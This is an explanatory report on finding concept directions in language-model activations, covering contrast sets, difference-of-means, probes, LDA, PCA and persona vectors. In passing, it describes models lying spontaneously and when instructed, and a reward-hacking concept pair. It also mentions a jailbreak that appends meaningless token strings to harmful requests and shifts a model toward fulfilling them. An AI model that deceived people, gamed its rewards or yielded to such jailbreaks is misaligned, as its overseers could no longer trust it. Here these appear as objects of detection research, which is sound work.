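# Finding Concept Directions in Neural Network Activations, with and without Contrast Sets

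## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal activations along which the presence or strength of some concept, such as honesty or the French language, should vary. Researchers look for these directions to detect a concept while a network runs and to make it stronger or weaker in the output. The usual method is to compare the network's activations on a contrast set, which consists of one group of inputs that shows the concept and another that lacks it or shows its opposite. Newer methods try to do without the labels on the two groups, or without the groups altogether, partly because the direction depends on the comparison, so a researcher who picks a different opposite for the same concept can get a different vector.

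### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. In this report, an activation is the vector a network computes for an input at a given layer. A language model computes one for each token at each layer.

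It matters at which token a researcher reads the activation, because in these models information flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the pair "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the token "bar", the model has processed the same words in both sentences, so no method could distinguish the pub from the metal rod there. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can carry information from all the tokens before it. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a story after the first fifty.

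Researchers look for directions rather than inspecting the numbers in the vector one at a time because the residual stream has no preferred axes. If every vector in it were rotated, and the weights that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the network's output would be exactly the same. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single number in an activation to represent a concept, and a concept may well be spread over all of them.

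### Reading along a direction and pushing along it

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Let the activation on some sentence be h = (1, 4, 2) and the concept direction be v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h on v is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Researchers use this number as the sentence's score for the concept.

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs. Adding 5v = (3, 0, 4) turns h into (4, 4, 6), whose projection is 7.2, which is 5 more than before. Ablation removes the component along v. Subtracting 2.2v from h leaves (−0.32, 4, 0.24), whose projection is zero. The middle number stays at 4 in both cases because v's middle entry is 0. The later layers then process the altered vector, and the researcher examines the output.

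The effect can be easy to see in real models. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, a prompt in which a user asks to be persuaded that the model is better than its rivals. They pushed the activations at one layer by half the length of a typical activation there. The model wrote "I am the ultimate genius" when pushed towards overclaiming, and offered to discuss its capabilities and limitations when pushed the opposite way.

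A score of 2.2 means little until it is compared with the scores of other inputs. The usual summary of that comparison is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three sentences with the concept score 2.2, 1.9 and 0.7, and three without it score 1.1, 0.4 and −0.3. The positive sentence scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs (the exception is 0.7 against 1.1), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If v pointed the other way, every score would change sign and the AUROC would be 1/9. The direction would still separate the two groups well, but with positive examples tending to score lower.

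Many different vectors can sort the same examples well, so a high AUROC does not identify a single direction. When Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from only eight stories on each side, the median AUROC on unseen stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, built from separate batches of eight, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose above 0.9.

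### The linear representation hypothesis

The arithmetic above works for any vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that concepts correspond to directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that most later work uses, in which an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature of the input and each x is that feature's strength. They expected this because most of the computation in a layer is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

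The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims that need separate evidence: that a concept can be read off along a direction, and that moving the activation along a direction changes the concept in the model's output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the first representation formation and the second representation use. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, can support only the claim about formation, because an activation may contain information that no later layer uses. The formation claim also has weaker and stronger forms. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes classes that a linear classifier can separate from concepts with one consistent direction between two values, and only a consistent direction is much use for manipulation.

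*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) examines when the vector for reading a concept matches the vector for steering it. For reading, it uses pairs of output words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the differences between the vectors in all such pairs point the same way, the log-odds of one word over the other depend linearly on the projection along that common direction. For steering, it uses pairs of contexts, such as one about a king and one about a queen that differ only in "He" and "She". The difference between their vectors must not change any concept that can vary independently of the target. Adding such a vector provably shifts only the target concept. The reading and steering vectors coincide only under a specially chosen inner product, which changes which vectors count as perpendicular.

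Ordinary data rarely meet these strong conditions. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe could learn that correlation along with the concept. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems cover only the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers, a mismatch that has no settled explanation.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, has counterexamples, while the weak form, that some are, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset. Their best illustration is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes for black and white discs were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "my disc"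 and "your disc" reached 99%. The network did represent the board position along directions, but the contrast between black and white had missed them.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of these that fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and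 colleagues said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Concepts interfere with each other when the directions that store them are not perpendicular. Suppose a network with two dimensions stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A happy text without a cat in it has the activation (0.6, 0.8), and its projection on the cat direction is 0.6 when it should be 0. Reading with the vector (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The best vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the one along which the network stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) build their analysis in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* on this distinction. They prove that if at most k of m features are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read all of them with dot products, to within a small error, and that not many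 fewer will do. Because this number grows only logarithmically with m but quadratically with k, a network can store a very large number of concepts if only a few of them are present in any one text.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept has a direction, the direction recovered from a finite contrast set may also include other factors that happened to occur alongside the concept.

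Some concepts may not fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Experiments that altered the activations indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such a circle to compute sums like "two days after Monday". A contrast set of Monday and Thursday sentences would give a line across the circle. If the days were evenly spaced, Saturday would score halfway between Monday and Thursday because it is two days from each, so the score would not identify Saturday sentences.

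Engels and colleagues' further interpretation, that the circle represents time continuously, with late Monday leaning towards Tuesday, now looks doubtful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Seven separate states in a plane fit these results better than a continuous circle does, though both representations need more than one direction.

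### Early history

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which here represent each word as a single fixed vector of 300 numbers. They took the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and extracted the main component the differences shared. They used it to measure gender stereotypes in the names of occupations and then to remove them. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses. In the same year, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image network and found the image classes easier to separate in deeper layers. They also found that probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits could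 reduce the error from 8% to 2%, an early sign that a probe can work without reflecting anything the network has learned. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which represent user-chosen concepts in image networks. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied a similar approach to large language models and called it representation engineering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) classifies their work as a method of activation steering.

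### Three grades of supervision

Methods for finding directions differ in how much the researcher supplies beforehand.

With a labelled contrast set, the researcher supplies two labelled groups of inputs and finds the direction using a difference in means or a linear probe. This is the most common method, and it has become cheap. Scherbakov and colleagues spent about $500 to have language models write about two million stories for 1,036 pairs of concepts and their opposites. They define each direction by a pair because a concept's name alone doesn't determine the direction. For example, honesty could be contrasted with lying or with tact. Some concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural opposite, as Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

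With unlabelled contrast pairs, the researcher writes the pairs, such as a statement completed once as true and once as false, but does not tell the method which member is true. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, works this way. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) classifies it as unsupervised, which is fair in that it uses no labels. But the researcher still chooses how the two members of each pair differ, and without labels the resulting direction may point toward false instead of true.

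Methods that use no contrast set search for structure in activations from a large body of ordinary text. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish probes, which test for a property named in advance, from dictionaries of directions learned from unlabelled data. Sparse autoencoders are the main example of such dictionaries, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe them as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers don't have to choose an opposite for a concept, but they must afterwards examine the texts on which each direction is active to work out what, if anything, it represents.

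## Choosing the opposite and building the contrast set

A researcher who wants a direction for honesty has to decide what to compare honesty with, such as lying or tactful silence. The usual method subtracts the average activation on the comparison examples from the average on the honest examples, so both sets affect the direction equally.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the first rising with the truth of what a speaker says and the second with how much the speaker reveals. Suppose also that honest statements average (2, 2), lies (−2, 2) and tactful silences (0, −2). Honesty minus lying gives (4, 0), while honesty minus silence gives (2, 4), and the cosine between these two "honesty directions" is only 0.45. Scaled to length 1, the second direction gives honest statements an average score of 2.7, lies 0.9 and silences −1.8. It would be a poor lie detector because lies score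 closer to honest statements than to silences. Collecting more honest statements would not bring the two directions together, because the honest average cancels out when one direction is subtracted from the other. The difference, (2, −4), is the average for silence minus the average for lying.

Real vectors also depend on which opposite is chosen. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, built directions for the word "bank" against five related words, including "treasury" and "lender". The cosines between these directions were only about 0.3 to 0.4.

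A contrast set can pair a concept with its opposite or with its absence. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the first comparison bipolar, as when "This film is wonderful" is paired with "This film is awful", and the second unipolar, as when it is paired with "This film lasts two hours". For sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression, they pushed activations the same distance along each kind of direction and measured the effect with a classifier trained to separate the two opposing poles. The bipolar direction moved the classifier's standardised score by 0.29 on average and the unipolar one by 0.06. Training the classifier on opposing poles favours the bipolar direction, so the result is stronger evidence that the directions differ than that one is better.

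A direction between two opposites also doesn't represent the subject they share. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), adding the positive-minus-negative sentiment vector to a small Gemma model gave a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, where it suppressed the negative sentiment. Reversing the vector gave 0.21 and 0.72, respectively. A researcher who wanted the model to express stronger sentiment of either kind would need something other than this vector.

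### What each kind of contrast leaves uncontrolled

Anything the two sides share on average cancels in the subtraction, so minimal pairs are meant to differ only in the concept. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits. One sentence in each pair is high in the trait and the other is low, and the two are matched for length, topic and sentence structure. The words that express the trait must still differ, so the direction may partly represent vocabulary. The model also reads these sentences rather than writing them, and the direction for reading about a careless person may not be the direction for behaving carelessly.

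A contrast set can pair the same text with opposite instructions, so that only the instruction differs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave Gemma 2 9B a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They trained a linear probe to tell which instruction had come before the statement. They left out the statement's last five tokens to keep the probe from using whether the claim turned out true. Using the same statement controls for its content, but the probe can still use anything else that the instruction changes, such as the model's treatment of the task as role-play.

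The wording of the instructions mattered far more than any other choice in the set-up. Natarajan and colleagues generated 57 pairs of instructions. Some targeted particular kinds of deception, and others only reworded the honest–dishonest contrast. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, against 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share explained by the pair was nearly the same, at 71.0%. On one test, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the default pair reached an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

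No single pair did well on every dataset. The default averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best all-round pair averaged 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results. "Deception" in these experiments covers several contrasts, and the probe for one can miss another.

Instructions can also combine two things. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the deceptive prompt tells the model both that it is dishonest and that it should assess the statement incorrectly. A direction from that contrast could represent deceiving someone or simply reversing the correct answer. The experiments also include a neutral instruction, so a researcher can at least check whether the truthful or the deceptive prompt caused a change.

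A researcher can instead wait for the behaviour to occur and compare responses that show it with responses that do not. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and a judge model sorted the replies. In activations on the response, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.52 (for making things up) and 0.44 (for leaving things out) with directions from instructed deception. Chance was 0.011, so the directions clearly overlap, but far from completely. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01.

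Using spontaneous behaviour gives the researcher less control. The model's responses determine which scenarios end up on the deceptive side, so that side may contain more of one kind of scenario. The labels are also less certain than labels based on an instruction. On 120 responses that Luikham checked by hand, the judge agreed with the human rating 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

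Random text is the easiest negative set to collect, but it controls for the least. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested concept detection on data from the AxBench benchmark, where one concept is references to JSON, a format for storing data. JSON passages differ from random text simply by being about programming, so a direction for programming would separate the two nearly as well as a direction for JSON. AxBench therefore adds hard negatives, such as code that handles data structures without mentioning JSON, but it has only two to eight of these per concept, compared with 36 random negatives.

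### Many other concepts as the opposite

The average of many other concepts can stand in for an opposite, which helps when a concept has none. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used this to find a direction for "Jupiter". They gave the model the word alone, took its activation, and subtracted the average activation over 100 baseline words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". They adapted the method from 2025 work by Jack Lindsey, who used the input "Tell me about" followed by the word and took the activation at the last token. Wybitul and colleagues instead took it at the word itself, because they were interested in early layers, where little information has yet moved to later tokens.

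The subtraction is necessary because all activations share a large component. Suppose two unrelated words had the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity would be 0.99. Subtracting a baseline of (10, 0, 0) from each leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular.

Wybitul and colleagues chose this method over prompt pairs like "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings" to avoid picking up quirks of the prompts. Their results suggest that the vectors carry the concept. They generated images whose activations matched the vectors, and GPT-5, told only the category, recognised the animal in more than half of the animal images generated from layer 1 vectors. But the baseline controls only for what words have in common on average. "Jupiter" also differs from most of the list because it is a proper name, and the word alone could mean either the planet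 or the god.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same idea to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, using stories instead of single words. Hollowell (2026) repeated their procedure on Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, and did not name the emotion in them. Hollowell ran the stories through Gemma and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average over all 171 emotions.

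A final cleaning step uses activations on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. Hollowell found the main directions along which these activations vary, enough to account for half their variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. This reduced the vectors' variance by 18%. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, all but two clearly showed the intended emotion.

Scherbakov and colleagues object that a vector of this kind depends on which other concepts are on the list. Most emotions on such a list are negative, so subtracting the average emotion from calm gives a vector that points mostly from unpleasant to pleasant rather than from anxious to calm. They add that the stories for different emotions have different plots and characters, and that the cleaning step removes only part of the resulting differences.

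Hollowell's results give some support to the first objection. Across the 171 vectors, the main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It correlated with human ratings at 0.72 and was stable with a smaller set of emotions. The arousal axis, which separates excited from quiet emotions, reached 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

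### Contrast sets written by language models

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits that a largely automatic procedure derives from a description of the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) uses such a procedure. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts, questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring rubric. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.

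*Neural Transparency* (2025) used a contrast set of typical size, with five pairs of system prompts written by Claude Haiku 3.5 and 400 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Because models do not always follow a prompt, the procedure kept only responses to positive prompts with trait ratings above 50 and responses to negative prompts with ratings below 50. It then averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, averaged the results over the responses on each side, and took the difference between the two sides.

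Small differences in this filter affect what cancels between the two sides. Filtering each response separately can leave a question on only one side, so its topic becomes part of the direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which covers altruism, avoids this by keeping a pair only if both responses pass.

Procedures called "persona vector" also use different opposites. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses negative prompts that request the opposite of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, defines the negative side as responses that do not express the trait. By the arithmetic above, these two choices can give different directions for the same trait, even in the same model.

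Persona vectors need questions that a model can answer with or without the trait. Single words have no such questions, so Wang and colleagues used clues from a guessing game instead. To contrast "bank" with "treasury", they used two prompts that each ask the model to guess a word from four clues. Both prompts include "money" and "finance". The positive prompt adds "teller" and "account", and the negative prompt adds "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same area of meaning, so the difference between them should come from the clues that fit only one of the words.

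The procedure is fully automatic. It looks up related words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and GPT-4o keeps those that belong to the same area as the target, are not synonyms, and could plausibly be confused with it. GPT-4o then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters discard lists that give the answer away, lists that fail a second check by GPT-4o, lists that a probe on the studied model's activations separates with an AUROC below 0.70, and near-duplicates. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

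The vectors had fairly specific effects on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored sentence completions from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the target word. The average was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the related word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. But the vector for "bank" against "treasury" worked poorly on sentences that suggested "lender". Averaging the vectors for five related words raised the score on such sentences to 0.79, and sentences that suggested words left out of the average still scored 0.59. Averaging over several opposites can therefore partly correct a direction that is too narrow.

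Wang and colleagues also built a direction for honesty, with "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" as its opposites. They had to choose these by hand, because looking up neighbouring words in a dictionary does not show which failures of honesty matter.

### 1,036 concepts and two million stories

Feature Stories, the dataset that Scherbakov and colleagues released in October 2026, combines written stories with a named opposite for each concept. Its 1,036 pairs fall into 148 classes and cover honesty, cruelty, planning styles and code with bugs. The only human input for each pair is a one- or two-sentence description. In the description for genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, for example, one agent works towards the intended goal while the other finds ways to get credit without achieving it.

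For each pair, two language models each wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations per combination. This produced 1,000 stories per side, at a cost of about $0.48 per pair. The models first wrote a shared situation and then both stories from it, so that characters and circumstances would cancel in the subtraction. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted directions from base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

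Directions computed from eight stories on each side classify well, but their cosine similarity to each other is only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 and the median AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997.

Sampling error accounts for these cosines. Let s be the squared length of the true difference between the two sides, and e the squared length of the error in one estimate. The errors in two independent estimates are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the cosine between the estimates is about s/(s + e). A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 means e is 1.1 to 1.6 times s. With 16 times as many stories, e should be 16 times smaller, which gives a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, as measured.

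This error does little harm to classification because most of it lies along directions in which the two sides do not differ. It affects positive and negative stories about equally, so most of the gap between them remains. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a researcher has enough data to interpret the direction, compare it with others or use it for steering.

Sampling error also complicates comparisons between contrast sets. If directions built with two different opposites have a cosine of 0.5, sampling error alone could explain the difference when directions from two batches with the same opposite also have a cosine of only 0.5. Comparing opposites therefore requires measuring the cosine between same-opposite batches as well.

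Keeping the stories in matched pairs seems to help. Directions from two halves of the full set, with 500 stories on each side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. The formula above predicts only about 0.98, but it is based on batches whose two sides were sampled independently. The halves kept each story with its counterpart, so differences between situations cancelled within each pair.

A concept needs more data when the two sides of its contrast use similar words, because its direction converges more slowly. In all three model families, truthfulness against lying, egoism against altruism, and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs. Safety researchers most want directions for concepts like these, but enough stories for a typical pair may be too few for them.

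### How well the story directions hold up

The directions also worked on kinds of stories that were not used to build them. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out a whole language, genre or story-writing model, the median AUROC on the omitted stories was at least 0.993. But the cosine between a direction built from the omitted group and one built from all the others was about 0.95 for languages, 0.92 for genres and 0.87 for story-writing models. The direction therefore depends partly on which model wrote the stories, which the AUROC does not show.

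In *PERSONA*, steering scores remained high when other models, including small open ones, wrote the contrasting prompts, but the scores could stay high even if the direction changed. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) isolates the writing model's influence on emotion vectors by running each of two models on its own stories and the other's.

Near-perfect scores on stories are also less impressive than they look, because a simple scorer that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases reached a median AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. In the pair about admitting errors, for example, "sorry" occurred in 39 of 200 stories on one side and none on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each with neutral nouns, and extracted the directions again. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.94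 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest had 0.78. Most of these directions therefore do not depend on a handful of words, though the test left phrasing and less distinctive vocabulary in place.

Scherbakov and colleagues also ran a harder test on real text. For each concept and each opposite, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each of two samples, one of 128,000 chatbot conversations and one of 128,000 web passages. A judge model then checked the highest-scoring places in those texts. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model, and about nine in ten pairs had at least 64 from a single source. But only 49 to 54% of the selected texts contained a confirmed example, even though they were the top 0.1% for their concept. The test also doesn't measure how many examples of a concept received low scores.

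To test steering, Scherbakov and colleagues had the three chat models answer 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 pairs while pushing the activations towards one side or the other. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying on topic and being fluent, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. At the best layer and strength, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27, depending on the model. But at the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's answers were badly repetitive when it was pushed towards the antagonist.

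Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that the named concept is present, since a concept with a nearby direction can also produce one. In Qwen3-8B, warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.94 with empathy against indifference. The two directions are measurably distinct, but a text that scores high on one will usually score high on the other. The 1,036 directions overlap so much that 46 dimensions account for 90% of their combined variation. The largest component runs from good to bad and accounts for 23 to 25% of the variation. Many pairs set something admirable against something objectionable, so naming an opposite has not removed the general contrast between positive and negative that Scherbakov and colleagues criticised in the emotion vectors.

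The other limit they name is that producing stories for a much larger dictionary of concepts would still be expensive, even though many concepts need fewer than 1,000 stories per side.

Even with an unlimited budget, someone would have to think of the concepts first. Scherbakov and colleagues drafted the descriptions with help from language models and chose them for their relevance to AI safety. They later used the directions to study jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. In Qwen3-8B, one of the largest shifts was towards fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher. That is informative, but the ranking could contain only the 1,036 listed pairs. If the string worked mainly through some property that nobody had listed, the top of the ranking would still have been filled by the listed concepts closest to that property.

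## Computing a direction from the two sets of activations

A researcher runs the model on every input in the contrast set, records one activation vector for each, and reduces the two groups of vectors to a single direction. Researchers using the same model and contrast set can still get different directions if they record activations in different places or use different formulas. Some formulas find the direction that best separates the two groups, while others find the direction that leads from one group to the other.

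### Choosing the layer and the token

One way to decide where to read is to test which activations affect the answer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a label. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied its activations into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. The answer "TRUE" became more likely when they copied activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already represent the answer. They therefore read the activation at the statement's full stop, in layer 15.

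Taking activations at the full stop worked better than taking them at the last word of the statement, where they sometimes clustered by the word itself, such as "China", whether or not the statement was true. However, LLaMA-2-70B collected the relevant information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

A simpler method is to compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* for directions meant to separate correct from incorrect programs. They tested the directions by using them to pick the correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, averaging the activations over all the program's tokens gave 71 to 77% accuracy, compared with 48 to 54% for the last token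 alone. On HumanEval, an easier set, the last token gave 65 to 75%, compared with 50 to 64% for averaging.

The held-out data should resemble the data on which the researcher will use the direction. Ribeiro and colleagues also built directions from programs paired with copies containing one deliberate bug. When they chose the layer using such pairs, average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 19.6%, worse than guessing. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench raised the average to 32.9% with the same directions.

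A good layer for detection may be a poor one for steering. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that steering a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model worked best around layer 13. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives one reason steering can fail at a layer that contains the concept. A nonlinear probe may find the concept there even though the mean difference doesn't yet line up with the matrix that turns activations into scores for output words. Adding the mean difference then has little effect on the output.

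Researchers can avoid choosing a single layer. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compute directions at every layer, project the activations onto these directions, and train a second predictor on the combined scores.

### Three formulas that use the labels

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The positives are (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the negatives are (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Each positive equals its matching negative plus (2, 0). These points could arise if the concept contributes (1, 0) when present and (−1, 0) when absent, and the text's topic contributes either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Each topic appears once in each set, so topic is not a confound.

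The difference in means is

v = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so v = (2, 0). Projecting on v's direction gives 3 and −1 for the positives and 1 and −3 for the negatives. With a threshold of 0, halfway between the averages, two of the four are right, so accuracy is 50%. The topic changes the first number more than the concept does.

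Logistic regression estimates the probability that an activation h is positive as p = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. It picks w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. In the example it settles on the direction w = (1, −1). Both positives score 1 and both negatives score −1, so accuracy is 100%. Other directions also separate the four points, but logistic regression on separable data converges to the one with the widest margin.

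Im and Li show that when training starts from weights of zero, the first step points close to the mean difference. In the example, the first step points along (1, 0), and further steps turn the direction towards (1, −1). The result therefore depends on how long training runs. It also depends on any penalty for large weights, since a strong penalty keeps the direction near the mean difference.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference directly:

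w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with each activation measured from its own group's average. Its inverse reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot within a group. Marks and Tegmark prove that LDA and logistic regression give the same direction with unlimited data when both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

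In the example, activations vary within each group only along (1, 1), so Σ has no inverse. The same is true for real contrast sets whenever they have fewer examples than the activation has dimensions. The usual fix is to add a small number to Σ's diagonal. Adding 0.1 gives a direction proportional to (4.1, −4), which is nearly (1, −1), while adding a very large number returns the direction to approximately (1, 0). Another common fix, the pseudo-inverse, ignores directions without variation, so here it would give (1, 1), the topic direction.

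### PCA of pair differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For the four activations, this is about (0.75, 0.66), which is closer to the topic direction than to the concept direction. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other before running PCA removes whatever the two share. Andy Zou and colleagues used PCA of pair differences in *Representation Engineering* (2023), generally with 5 to 128 pairs.

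However, PCA normally begins by subtracting the average from all the vectors. The difference within pair i is dᵢ = δ + eᵢ, where δ is the mean difference and eᵢ is that pair's deviation from it. If every dᵢ points from the negative example to the positive one, the average is δ, and subtracting it leaves only the eᵢ. In the example, both differences are (2, 0), so both become (0, 0) and there is no top component, as Im and Li point out for this ideal case.

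With less tidy data, PCA does return an answer, so the mistake is harder to notice. If the two differences were (2, 1) and (2, −1), centring would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), and PCA would return (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the direction the researcher wanted.

Beaglehole and colleagues multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random before PCA. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes little, and the covariance becomes roughly δδᵀ plus the covariance of the eᵢ. In the example above, multiplying the second difference by −1 gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Centring leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and PCA returns (1, 0).

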